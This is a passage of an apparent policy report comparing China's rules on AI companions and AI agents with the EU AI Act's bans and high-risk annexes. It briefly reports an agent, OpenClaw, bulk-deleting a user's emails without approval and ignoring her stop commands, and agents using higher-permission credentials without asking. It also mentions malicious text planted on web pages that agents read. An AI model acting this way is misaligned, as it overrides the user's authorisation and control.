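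Still, the firms had reasons to be careful. Any character a user writes can become a virtual partner, and the ban on virtual partners for minors has no exception for providers who did not intend this use. To keep custom characters inside a general chatbot, ByteDance would have had to identify the minors among hundreds of millions of users. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reported that regulators had not yet issued detailed standards and that analysts expected other firms to move such features into separate apps too. According to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), Alibaba was taking its features offline until it worked out how to comply.

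The fines are negligible for ByteDance, so they do not explain the caution. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider up to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation or committing a serious one, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. But they can also suspend new registrations or order the provider to stop the service, and a company with one very large app has more to lose from that than a small competitor does.

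The measures may not have been the only cause of the shutdowns. Doubao referred to "product function adjustments" in its notice. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features with little commercial future. Given the timing, the measures were most likely the main reason, but the companies might have kept the feature if it had been profitable.

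Just Security reports that smaller companion apps kept running, so users could still go elsewhere. On Maoxiang, the mode for minors offers only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. However, the app's privacy policy provides only that it "may" require age verification, and a child can register with an adult's identity or telephone number. If lonely teenagers moved from Doubao to an app built for companionship, the withdrawal may have left them less protected. Adults also lost their tutors and writing partners as well as their companions.

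Much of the trouble comes from the phrase "sustained emotional interaction", which providers have to interpret for themselves. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose defining the core concepts with a general description and a list of examples, separating the duties of direct and indirect providers, and considering users' mental condition as well as their age. The examples would help the maker of a language tutor more than the maker of a writing assistant, because a writing assistant can change category without any change to its code when a user gradually starts to confide in it.

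### A "negative list" that requires licences

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, first published a model for a general AI law in 2023. The proposed law would centre on a "negative list" of products and services that need a licence. A national AI authority would draw up the list, and all other products and services would only have to be filed.

Under the proposal, a company would need a licence to offer a product on the negative list and would have to make a filing for any other product. The name is therefore misleading for anyone who expects a negative list to contain bans. China's market access negative list also requires approval for most of its entries, but it allows free entry for anything unlisted. In effect, the proposal would create a positive list of risky products, each admitted by licence, and a register of the rest.

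A good argument for this is that officials could concentrate on a few dangerous products and use the filings to see what else was on the market, which should help them notice harms sooner. Nobody would have to amend a statute before a new use could begin.

But requiring companies to file everything else could be a heavy burden. If the duty covered small business tools as well as public chatbots, the company with the repair requests would have to file the system that ranks them, and the regulator would have to process a great many similar filings. If the regulator reviewed those filings as thoroughly as the CAC now reviews chatbots, the lighter route would become a second licensing system.

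Because the list would also name products and services, the authority would face the usual choice with a general-purpose model: require a license for its harmless uses, such as writing poetry, as well as its dangerous ones, or require only filing for both. Nobody could tell how strict the law was until the authority had written the list. Under the same text, one government could require licenses for a dozen products and another for most of the industry.

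The model law has no legal force, and China still has no general AI statute. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long, 2026) explains that the drafters of the humanlike-interaction measures therefore had to rely on other laws. The final version cites the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, among others. Regulators have also continued to add rules for particular risks. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, measures from March 2026 require ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks, and expert review for certain high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health.

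The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation and on laws about data, computing power, algorithms and "key application scenarios", according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The briefing also quotes Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, who thinks "small-incision" legislation can deal with typical risks while products are changing so fast. The measures on AI companions are one example. If Beijing continues in this way, companies will have to check a growing number of separate rules to find out whether their products are listed.

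## China's 2026 policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator (CAC), economic planning agency and industry ministry (MIIT) issued the country's first national policy devoted to AI agents. The policy is a set of "implementation opinions", a form of guidance. Its 38 points include a list of 19 scenarios in which it promotes the use of agents, and an instruction to regulators about sensitive sectors that, in English translation, looks like the start of a positive list.

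The agencies define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation printed in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. A chatbot that can recommend a plumber but not book one lacks the last of these abilities, execution. Most of the chatbot "agents" that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew in July would probably fall outside the definition. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gave phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples, and named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the main risks.

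The same definition covers an assistant that reserves restaurant tables and an agent that dispatches electricity. The agencies therefore separated agents by both the setting and the type of decision.

### The 19 scenarios

Points 15 to 33 each describe one scenario, in five groups.

| Field | Scenarios | One thing the agencies want |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Research; product development | Agents that design and run experiments |
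| Industry | Manufacturing; energy and resources; transport; farming; finance | Agents that dispatch electricity |
| Consumption | Phones and other devices; culture and tourism; commercial services | Easier online shopping and bill payment |
| Public welfare | Education; health care; employment; information services | Agents that draw up treatment plans |
| Social governance | Government services; courts; public safety; cities; tendering | Agents that review evidence |

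This list is a promotional catalogue like those of Xiamen and Shenzhen, but it does not name buyers or give telephone numbers. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the policy as part of the "AI Plus" programme. The agencies "explore", "develop" and "promote" agents in these fields and do not forbid them elsewhere. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls the approach "top-down", in contrast with Singapore's framework for agents.

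The entries would also be too broad to work well as permits. Point 28, on information services, groups real-time translation, content moderation, emotional counselling and "public opinion guidance" in a single scenario, so treating it as a permit would approve translation tools and propaganda tools together.

### Permissible scenarios in sensitive sectors

Point 11 divides agents into tiers by their setting and possible effects. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the ministry in charge "shall determine permissible application scenarios" and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as office work and everyday entertainment, the agencies prefer self-assessment by companies, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

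If regulators name the permissible scenarios in a sector, this suggests that all others there are forbidden, which would make point 11 a positive list for part of the economy. But this reading depends heavily on the word "permissible", which comes from Geopolitechs' English translation, and that translation is loose in places. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, prints the opening of the Chinese text beside its own version. The agencies write there that they want agents to spread "from the easy to the difficult" (先易后难), which Geopolitechs shortens to "gradual". Geopolitechs also translates "policies and regulations" (政策法规) as "laws and regulations", a legally significant difference.

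If the Chinese phrase is closer to "applicable scenarios", regulators would be deciding which uses need filing and testing, and point 11 would produce a list of regulated uses. Geopolitechs' commentary fits this weaker reading, since it discusses filing, testing, recalls and supervision by two authorities in sensitive sectors but mentions no ban on unlisted uses. The case for calling point 11 a positive list is therefore weak.

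Even on the stricter reading, regulators would need more than these opinions to enforce such a list. The rules for China's market access negative list require a firmer legal basis than a policy document, so a regulator would need one to bar companies from the market for medical agents altogether.

The agencies also left the default unclear, because they did not define "sensitive sectors" or set a rule for agents already at work in a sector before regulators determine its scenarios. Hospitals already use agents. According to CCTV News' *智能体多场景“上岗” 激活创新创业新动能* (2026), an agent at Beijing Tiantan Hospital drafts reports on head scans in under a minute, while a doctor takes 15 to 20 minutes to read a scan by hand. The hospital produces 400 to 500 such reports a day, and the drafts are almost 90 per cent accurate. If that means that one draft in ten has a mistake, doctors have to catch 40 or 50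 faulty drafts a day. The head of radiology said that they recheck every report.

Some ordinary businesses don't fit clearly into one tier. A company that manages rented flats could reasonably treat an agent that sorts repair requests as doing office work, and do its own assessment. If the agent also pays the plumber, an official might consider that a financial service. Point 11 has no test for an agent that moves between fields during a task.

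### Three classes of decision

Point 6 applies to every sector. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take alone. Users should have the right to know what the agent decides on its own, and the final say over those decisions. The agent must not go beyond what the user authorised.

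The agencies did not assign particular actions to these classes. Geopolitechs expects that ordinary product features, such as making payments, deleting files and approving loans, will become regulatory questions as a result. The following table, which is not from an official document, illustrates how a company might divide actions among the classes.

| | Only the user | The agent, if authorised | The agent alone |
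|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Sending savings to a new recipient | Paying a known plumber up to a set amount | Comparing prices |
| Files | Erasing records for good | Moving old files to a recycle bin | Finding duplicates |
| Loans | Granting or refusing a loan | Requesting a credit record | Flagging figures that do not add up |

The usefulness of an agent that makes payments depends heavily on the details of its authorisation. The opinions promote agents that help people shop and pay bills. In June 2026 the news site Xinhuanet, the research institute CAICT and others published an industry guide that grades assistant agents on five levels of security. The guide requires a person to review any operation on funds when an agent works in financial services (Cao and Xiang, 2026, *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*). That is sensible for a bank transfer, but if phone makers applied it to every bill, users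 would save little time. A standing authorisation that limits the amount and the recipient would keep most of the convenience.

In the best-known case of deletion, the user had drawn the boundary between the three classes correctly, but the agent crossed it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to check her inbox and told it to do nothing without her approval. It began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop, so she ran to her computer to end the process, according to IT168's *智能体进了业务，安全如何跟上？* (2026). Her instructions withheld authorisation, but the agent was still technically able to delete emails. Point 7 of the opinions calls for "behavioral guardrails", and a mail program that required the user to click before anything was deleted would have been one.

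Agents can also get round a boundary in other ways. In November, the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state research body, included "unauthorised autonomous action" in a list of ten agent risks. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) quotes the academy's description, in which an agent finds and uses credentials with higher permissions without asking the user. This leaves no record of an approval and can result in a deletion.

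Point 6 gives the final say to the user, who in bank lending is the loan officer. The loan applicant often needs protection more, but may never learn that an agent took part. According to Hualong Net's *银行智能体守牢风险底线* (2026), the agencies' scenario for finance calls for agents that help to identify risks during credit approval and predict defaults. This is more modest than automatic lending, but a loan officer may still follow the agent's risk score every time. China's personal information law may help the applicant more than point 6 does. The lawyer Maggie Meng explains in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* that the law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and gives a right to refuse them.

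Authorisation can also be too vague to limit an agent much. Meng points out that users of agents like OpenClaw, which usually run on the user's own machine, may simply grant system permissions, which let the agent read documents and passwords that nobody mentioned. In a government office, such an agent could break the 2025 guidelines by passing sensitive information to an unclassified model, even if no official typed it in. Some providers state in their terms that the software acts as the user's agent under civil law, so that the user is liable for whatever it does, including anything made possible by a careless click on "allow".

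### Legal weight

The opinions do not bind companies. They contain no penalties and no date of entry into force, and Meng describes them as a "policy document". The separate measures on humanlike services took effect on 15 July 2026, and some summaries mistakenly give that as the date the opinions became enforceable.

Meng's further view that the opinions provide "enforcement bases" goes too far. To punish an agent's maker, a regulator would have to use another instrument, such as the Cybersecurity Law, the personal information law or the measures on generative AI. These already cover much of what an agent does with data and content, but they cover its actions less well. Meng considers the legal responsibility for automatic orders and trades "quite vague".

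The opinions direct officials to draft further rules and standards, some of which will bind companies. Point 3 supports mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, media and public security. A hospital supplier would have to comply with such a standard, though it can ignore the opinions themselves at little risk.

### Filing, phones and identity codes

The clearest steps since May have concerned products rather than scenarios, and work on the tiers seems to have moved slowly. The city of Beijing issued ten measures on agents around the start of September, but they commit it only to "explore" tiered supervision, as Sun (2026) reports in *十条举措让智能体更“能干”*. By October, companies in Beijing had completed 259 filings of large models and 195 registrations of AI products. Phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao were among the products on file.

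China's top internet policy body recently issued a five-year plan that calls for better assessment and filing of AI agents and for a system of risk assessment in key fields, according to *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, argues that filing by developers and providers will not be enough, because users grant permissions carelessly and outsiders plant malicious text on web pages that agents read. He would divide duties among developers, providers, deployers and users according to how much control each had over the risk. He also wants plain warnings about what a permission allows, and logs that can serve as evidence.

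MIIT took the firmest step on 6 November, with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the ministry will add risk assessment and improve the tests that these devices undergo before they may connect to the network. The notice also requires companies to prepare a plan, have experts assess it and seek opinions before they offer an agent upgrade for phones already in use. Like the EU's rule on altered food additives, this prevents companies from changing a tested product without further review, but it could also delay security fixes unless the ministry provides a faster route for urgent ones.

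The notice also encourages app developers, whom point 6 leaves out, to declare whether agents may operate their apps. A delivery app can therefore refuse an agent even when a user has authorised it to order dinner. This protects apps from unwanted automation, but a large platform could also use it to keep out a competitor's agent.

Other officials have worked on ways to tell agents apart. A series of seven national standards on connecting agents, GB/Z 185—2026, was published by early July. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (Zhu, 2026) describes its provisions for identity codes, accounts, credentials and authentication. The "GB/Z" prefix marks a technical guidance document, which companies may decline to follow. The series therefore sets no legal entry threshold for agents' capabilities, although an official at the institute for electronics standards said that it sets one. An identity code would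 help an investigator find out whose agent took money from an account, but it would not show whether the agent should have had access to the account.

Companies have also made promises, as point 13 of the opinions invited them to. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a self-discipline convention with eight measures. Cui (2026) reports in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* that the signatories undertake to improve risk assessment, monitoring and emergency cut-offs, and to "strive" to ensure that models and plug-ins come from reliable sources. The convention is an industry initiative, so its value depends on whether firms that compete for the same users will accept slower or more cautious products. Much of it concerns connections between agents from different companies, which Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT,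 said were still in technical trials.

### Whether deployment comes first

Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", in contrast with "pause first, govern first". Much evidence supports this summary. The government has set adoption targets for agents, and Beijing offers up to 30 million yuan for eligible projects in computing, software and new uses of models. Phones with built-in agents were on sale before MIIT wrote its notice about them. One large manufacturer developed 13,000 agents in the first quarter of 2026, before the opinions existed, according to Caijing magazine research cited by IT168. Front-line workers in Chinese companies now build agents with AI coding tools. No ministry could approve each of these agents individually, and the filing rules for generative AI do not cover models that firms use only internally.

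For now, "deploy first" is accurate for a factory's scheduling agent, but it fits products for the public less well and is misleading for a new phone assistant. A chatbot provider must complete its filing before launch, and a phone with a built-in agent must pass the ministry's tests before it goes on the network. The three agencies also want to start with easy uses and move to difficult ones, which is a reason to allow an office assistant now and hold back an agent that decides court cases. How far they will hold back the difficult uses depends on what regulators do with point 11.

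Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts consider stories of agents escaping human control unrealistic, because people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. Adding rules along the way is reasonable if those limits work. A credit limit restricts how much an agent can lose on a bad purchase. Shutting an agent down is less dependable, since Yue managed it only after OpenClaw had begun acting on her emails, even though she was watching only one agent.

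## The EU's banned practices

The European Union's prohibition list for AI is Article 5 of the AI Act, which had eight entries when it took effect on 2 February 2025. Lawmakers have since added two more, on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material.

### The original eight bans

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Companies and public bodies may not use AI to:

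1. manipulate people, through subliminal or deceptive techniques, into decisions that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
2. exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same kind of harm;
3. score people over time on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or treatment out of proportion to what they did;
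4. predict whether a person will commit a crime, solely from a profile or an assessment of their personality;
5. build or expand facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
6. infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
7. sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
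8. identify people live in public places for law enforcement, for example by their faces, except for listed purposes.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* (2 December 2026). The first seven bans cover supplying a banned system in the EU as well as using it. The eighth, on live facial recognition by police, covers only use, so companies may sell these systems to police forces even though the police are rarely allowed to use them.

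Most of the bans in Article 5 combine a technique with a purpose, a place or an effect. If one part is missing, the ban does not apply. A company that manages rented flats can use AI to schedule repairs to burst pipes ahead of dripping taps. If it moved tenants down the repair queue because of a score based on years of their social media posts, it would probably break the third ban, on social scoring, since the posts have nothing to do with repairs.

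The Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it puts no duties on people who use AI in their private lives. An intelligence service may therefore use AI in ways for which a company could be fined €35 million.

### Emotion recognition and police cameras

The ban on inferring emotions depends on where the person is and the purpose of the inference. Suppose a housing company adds voice analysis to its repair line. Article 5 lets it rank tenants partly by how distressed they sound, because they are calling as customers, but it may not use the same software to detect boredom in its own call handlers. A shop in the EU could also use cameras like those in Guangdong's classrooms to infer its customers' emotions, if privacy law allowed it.

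The exception for medical and safety reasons depends on the system's intended purpose. A haulage firm might install cameras that detect panic or rage in its drivers and argue that they prevent crashes. That argument would be hard to defend if managers also looked at the results when deciding on promotions, even though the cameras and software would be the same. Article 5 has no approval procedure for this exception, so the employer decides whether its reason is good enough, and a regulator may not learn of that decision for years, if at all.

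The ban on live identification has far more elaborate exceptions. Police who want to scan the faces in a railway station for a kidnapped child need:

- a national law that permits such scans, because each member state decides whether to allow any of them;
- a listed purpose, in this case the search for a victim of abduction;
- an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and an entry for the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency;
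- permission from a court or an independent authority, which the police may request up to 24 hours after starting if the case is urgent.

They may then use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. If the court refuses permission after an urgent start, they must stop at once and delete the results. Nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based solely on the system's match.

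The permitted purposes are searching for victims and missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects. A suspect's alleged crime must be listed in Annex II of the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

For the police, this part of Article 5 works as a positive list. If a new kind of serious crime appears, officers have to wait for lawmakers to add it. The EU chose that default for one use by one kind of organisation, where a mistake could lead to the arrest of innocent people. The good reasons for that use are also few enough to list, whereas writing such a list for office software would be much harder.

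A determined police force could still get around the ban, because it covers only "real-time" identification. This includes identification after a short delay, so that nobody can avoid the rule by waiting a minute, but not searches of the previous day's recordings. The ban also doesn't apply to a shop that scans faces live to catch known thieves, unless the shop is acting on behalf of the police. The shop must comply with data protection law instead.

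### Eleven months from Grok to a ban

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X, a new image-editing tool. Within days people were using it to make realistic sexualised pictures of real women and girls. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics estimated that they made at least 6,700 on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. A group of 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) pushed for a ban.

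The timing was lucky because no new bill was needed. The Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus in late 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and delay its duties for high-risk systems, and it was already going through Parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Months since 5 January |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | First day covered by the count of Grok images | 0 |
| 11 March | Lawmakers strike a political deal on their amendments, including the ban | 2.1 |
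| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position | 2.6 |
| 7 May | Parliament and the national governments agree on the text | 4.0 |
| 24 July | Publication in the EU's Official Journal | 6.6 |
| 27 July | Entry into force | 6.7 |
| 2 December | The bans apply | 10.9 |

Lawmaking took less than seven of the eleven months, and companies had most of the rest to change their products. This was very quick for the EU, which took over three years to get the AI Act from proposal to adoption. A prohibition list would rarely grow faster than this without a public scandal and a suitable bill.

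How long the EU took depends heavily on the starting date. Apps that "undress" people, known as nudifiers, existed for years before Grok. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, recalls repeated scandals, including one in Spain in 2023 over faked nude pictures of girls. Counted from that scandal, the EU's response took about three years.

The invented figures used earlier to compare the two defaults show how much the start date matters. Counting from Grok, a ban takes eleven months, and the expected loss per unlisted use under a prohibition list is 0.05 × 100 × 11 = 55. That is slightly less than the 57 under a positive list, so one could conclude that a prohibition list works tolerably well. Counting from the girls in Spain, the ban takes 36 months and the loss rises to 180, which supports the opposite conclusion. The Spanish date seems fairer, because the harm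 had already started, even though most politicians had not yet noticed it. Neither calculation includes the permanent part of the harm, which arises because pictures that have spread online are very hard to remove.

Some of the images were already illegal. In January a Commission spokesperson had called the Grok content "clearly illegal". But existing laws dealt mainly with images and the people who spread them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on deepfakes of MEPs, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) object that the EU's rules act only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped lead the negotiations, gave this as the reason for targeting the tools. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

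### What the new bans cover

The first new ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material as an earlier EU directive defines it, including wholly synthetic material. It exempts people with a legal right to handle this material, such as police investigators.

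The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, describes at length what remains legal. The first ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or nudes of people who do not exist. A clothes shop may let customers try on swimwear virtually if no intimate parts show. Doctors may use AI on mammograms. Someone who owns an intimate picture may brighten it or change the background, but not make it more revealing.

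A website that advertises undressing classmates is easy to classify under a ban on "nudifier apps" because it is intended to produce the forbidden images. General image generators are harder to classify because nobody markets them for this. The original draft of the ban could have failed to cover Grok if it had applied only to systems built to undress people.

The drafters therefore added a second route to liability. Take a company that sells a photo editor for holiday pictures. A regulator would have to establish two things:

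1. The forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or functions, and users can get it without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that the company has seen or heard about.

If both are true, the company breaks the law by putting the editor on the market, regardless of how it advertises the editor and even if no customer has yet used it to undress someone in an image. An editor containing much the same model is legal if it has adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

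For a general-purpose system, this entry works more like a duty than a ban. The provider must install and maintain safeguards, as it might under a regulated-use list, but faces the fine for a banned practice if it fails to do so. This is a sensible way to include such systems in a list of prohibitions, because banning every model that could produce a forbidden image would remove most image generators from the market, and banning only those sold for that purpose would not cover the largest ones.

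A provider with adequate safeguards does not break the rule each time a user gets round them, though it must respond once it learns of the problem. The duty is therefore less absolute than Euronews (2026) suggested. It reported that developers of large models must build in "permanent safety blocks" and are directly responsible if somebody uses their systems to create such images.

Models that anyone can download are harder to control, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief written while the bill was being negotiated, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the ban but asked lawmakers to exclude legitimate uses and limit liability. Under the final preamble, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases its system. Köver explains that anyone who deliberately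 removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the result as a new system.

Organisations that use AI break the new bans only if they intend to make the forbidden material, so an advertising agency is not liable if its AI tool generates a nude image by accident. A teenager who uses an app at home to turn a classmate's picture into a nude is probably not liable under the AI Act, because it does not regulate private use. Criminal law may apply to the teenager, and Article 5 may apply to the company that supplied the app.

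### Yearly reviews and late guidelines

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list of banned practices in Article 5 needs changing. The Commission can only propose changes to this list, and Parliament and the national governments have to pass them as legislation. However, the Commission can amend parts of the list of high-risk uses itself.

In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society organisations complained that lawmakers had rushed the new bans through the wrong process when this yearly review already existed. They opposed the whole bill, which also delayed the high-risk duties, and did not want a popular ban to help it pass. Their worry about the bill is reasonable, but the review would have led to a separate legislative proposal, and women whose pictures were circulating in January would very likely have waited longer for a ban.

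Companies have had to prepare for both sets of bans without much help from the Commission. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices under EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the guidelines on the original eight bans came out on 4 February 2025, two days after those bans took effect. The guidelines contain explanations and practical examples but are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret Article 5. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December 2026, the day they began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies that needed to design their filters before then could consult the preamble in July.

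### Enforcement so far

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. Those ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The article also describes a test of ten sites using a realistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid harming a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person shown without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

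The test does not prove that each site broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people, and a site could in theory block real faces and accept invented ones, though that seems unlikely. The sites' main precaution was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. The preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture, and a tick by the person who uploaded it is weak evidence of that consent. Mantzarlis suggests settling the matter by giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or by letting testers use real photographs donated by volunteers.

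*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that Green MEPs who had campaigned for the ban commissioned the research, though this hardly matters when the finding is simply whether a website loads. Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone. The Austrian MEP Lena Schilling compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. One day is too short to judge the regulators, but the operators had known the date since July, and most had evidently decided to carry on.

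The main enforcers of Article 5 are national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and some of the national authorities are barely ready. Member states had to appoint theirs by 2 August 2025, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Sixteen months later Austria had still not named one, according to its Green party's press release *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026). Germany's network regulator took on the job only in the summer of 2026, with just over 40 new posts for its AI duties. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, set up its AI office about five months before the new bans applied.

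The Commission first acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services. In its announcement, it mentioned no investigation or fine under Article 5, for either the old bans or the new ones. National authorities may have opened cases that the Commission left out, but after 22 months it would probably have mentioned a large fine for one of the original eight practices.

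Acting against the platforms may well achieve more than fining the websites. An anonymous operator outside the EU can ignore a fine, but it still needs visitors, payments and somewhere to run its software. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sent photos to a model labelled as Alibaba's Qwen.

Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to be required to check whom they serve. They would also extend the ban to "gateway" sites, which advertise AI tools on pages about particular people but probably fall outside Article 5 because they do not supply an AI system themselves. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 50 MEPs, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. That count includes pages that are no longer online and names used only to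 attract searches. Eight MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and another 22 were named on gateway sites.

### Too narrow or too vague

Civil society groups mostly complain that the bans leave out too much. In its web page *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch criticises the EU for still permitting emotion recognition against "people on the move", such as migrants. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not protect a migrant at a border post, where a wrong guess about fear or dishonesty could do more damage than in an office. EDRi's joint paper adds that companies may still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

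In an earlier open letter, EDRi and others pointed out that the ban on predicting crime leaves out predictions about places and events. Police may use AI to forecast which streets will have burglaries next week. The ban also covers only predictions of crime, so a European police force that wanted a system like Huli District's to warn it of unrest could argue that it was forecasting protests, which are legal. Data protection law would still apply, but Article 5 might not.

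The official defence of keeping the bans narrow is that any ban must be proportionate, because it restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. The preamble makes this argument convincingly for the two new entries, since a broad ban on nude images would also affect artists and doctors. The argument is much weaker for the gap at the border, where a ban would not restrict anyone's expression. A better defence is that a use missing from Article 5 can still be high-risk and carry extra duties. That helps only once those duties apply, and the AI Omnibus has postponed them.

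The main problem for companies is usually that the rules are vague. They have to work out when a chatbot's persuasion "appreciably" impairs a decision, when harm is "significant" and when a safeguard is "adequate", and they risk fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover if they get it wrong. A cautious firm may remove lawful features, as ByteDance and Alibaba did with their custom characters. According to the AI Omnibus's preamble, consultations on the Act had shown a need for clarification.

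The usual reply is that precise wording would soon be out of date. If lawmakers had listed particular filters in July 2026, users would have found ways round some of them by December, and the list would have needed another amendment. A standard tied to the state of the art rises as the technology improves, without an amendment. But a provider cannot be sure in advance whether it complies. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Köver notes that users can get round the blocks. Regulators, and eventually the Court of Justice, will have to decide whether such safeguards "reliably prevent" the images, and their decision will affect far more people than what happens to ten nudifier websites.

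## The EU's annexes of high-risk uses

Two annexes of the EU AI Act form its regulated-use list of "high-risk" systems, which the Act allows but attaches duties to. Annex I covers AI in products such as lifts and toys, which other EU laws already regulate for safety. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, from education to border control.

A system outside both annexes carries none of these duties. A company that manages rented flats can use AI to rank repair requests by urgency, because no entry covers repairs. An AI system that scored the creditworthiness of people applying for a flat would be high-risk. Software that listens for distress in tenants' voices would normally be high-risk too, because Annex III covers emotion recognition where Article 5 does not ban it. Software that looks for distress in the wording of tenants' emails probably would not be, because emotion recognition under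 the Act requires biometric data, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not count the content of typed text as biometric.

The Act required the Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026. It released a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version will not be binding, but national authorities will probably start from it, so a company that disagrees with it will need good written reasons.

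### Products that need outside testing

Annex I lists laws, not individual products. They regulate machinery, toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, vehicles and aircraft, among other things. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is a product under one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product.
2. The law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

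A safety component can be a part meant to prevent harm, such as a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near, or a part whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that learns when a family is at home and sets the heating to match is not a safety component if the worst a fault could cause is a cold house or a higher bill.

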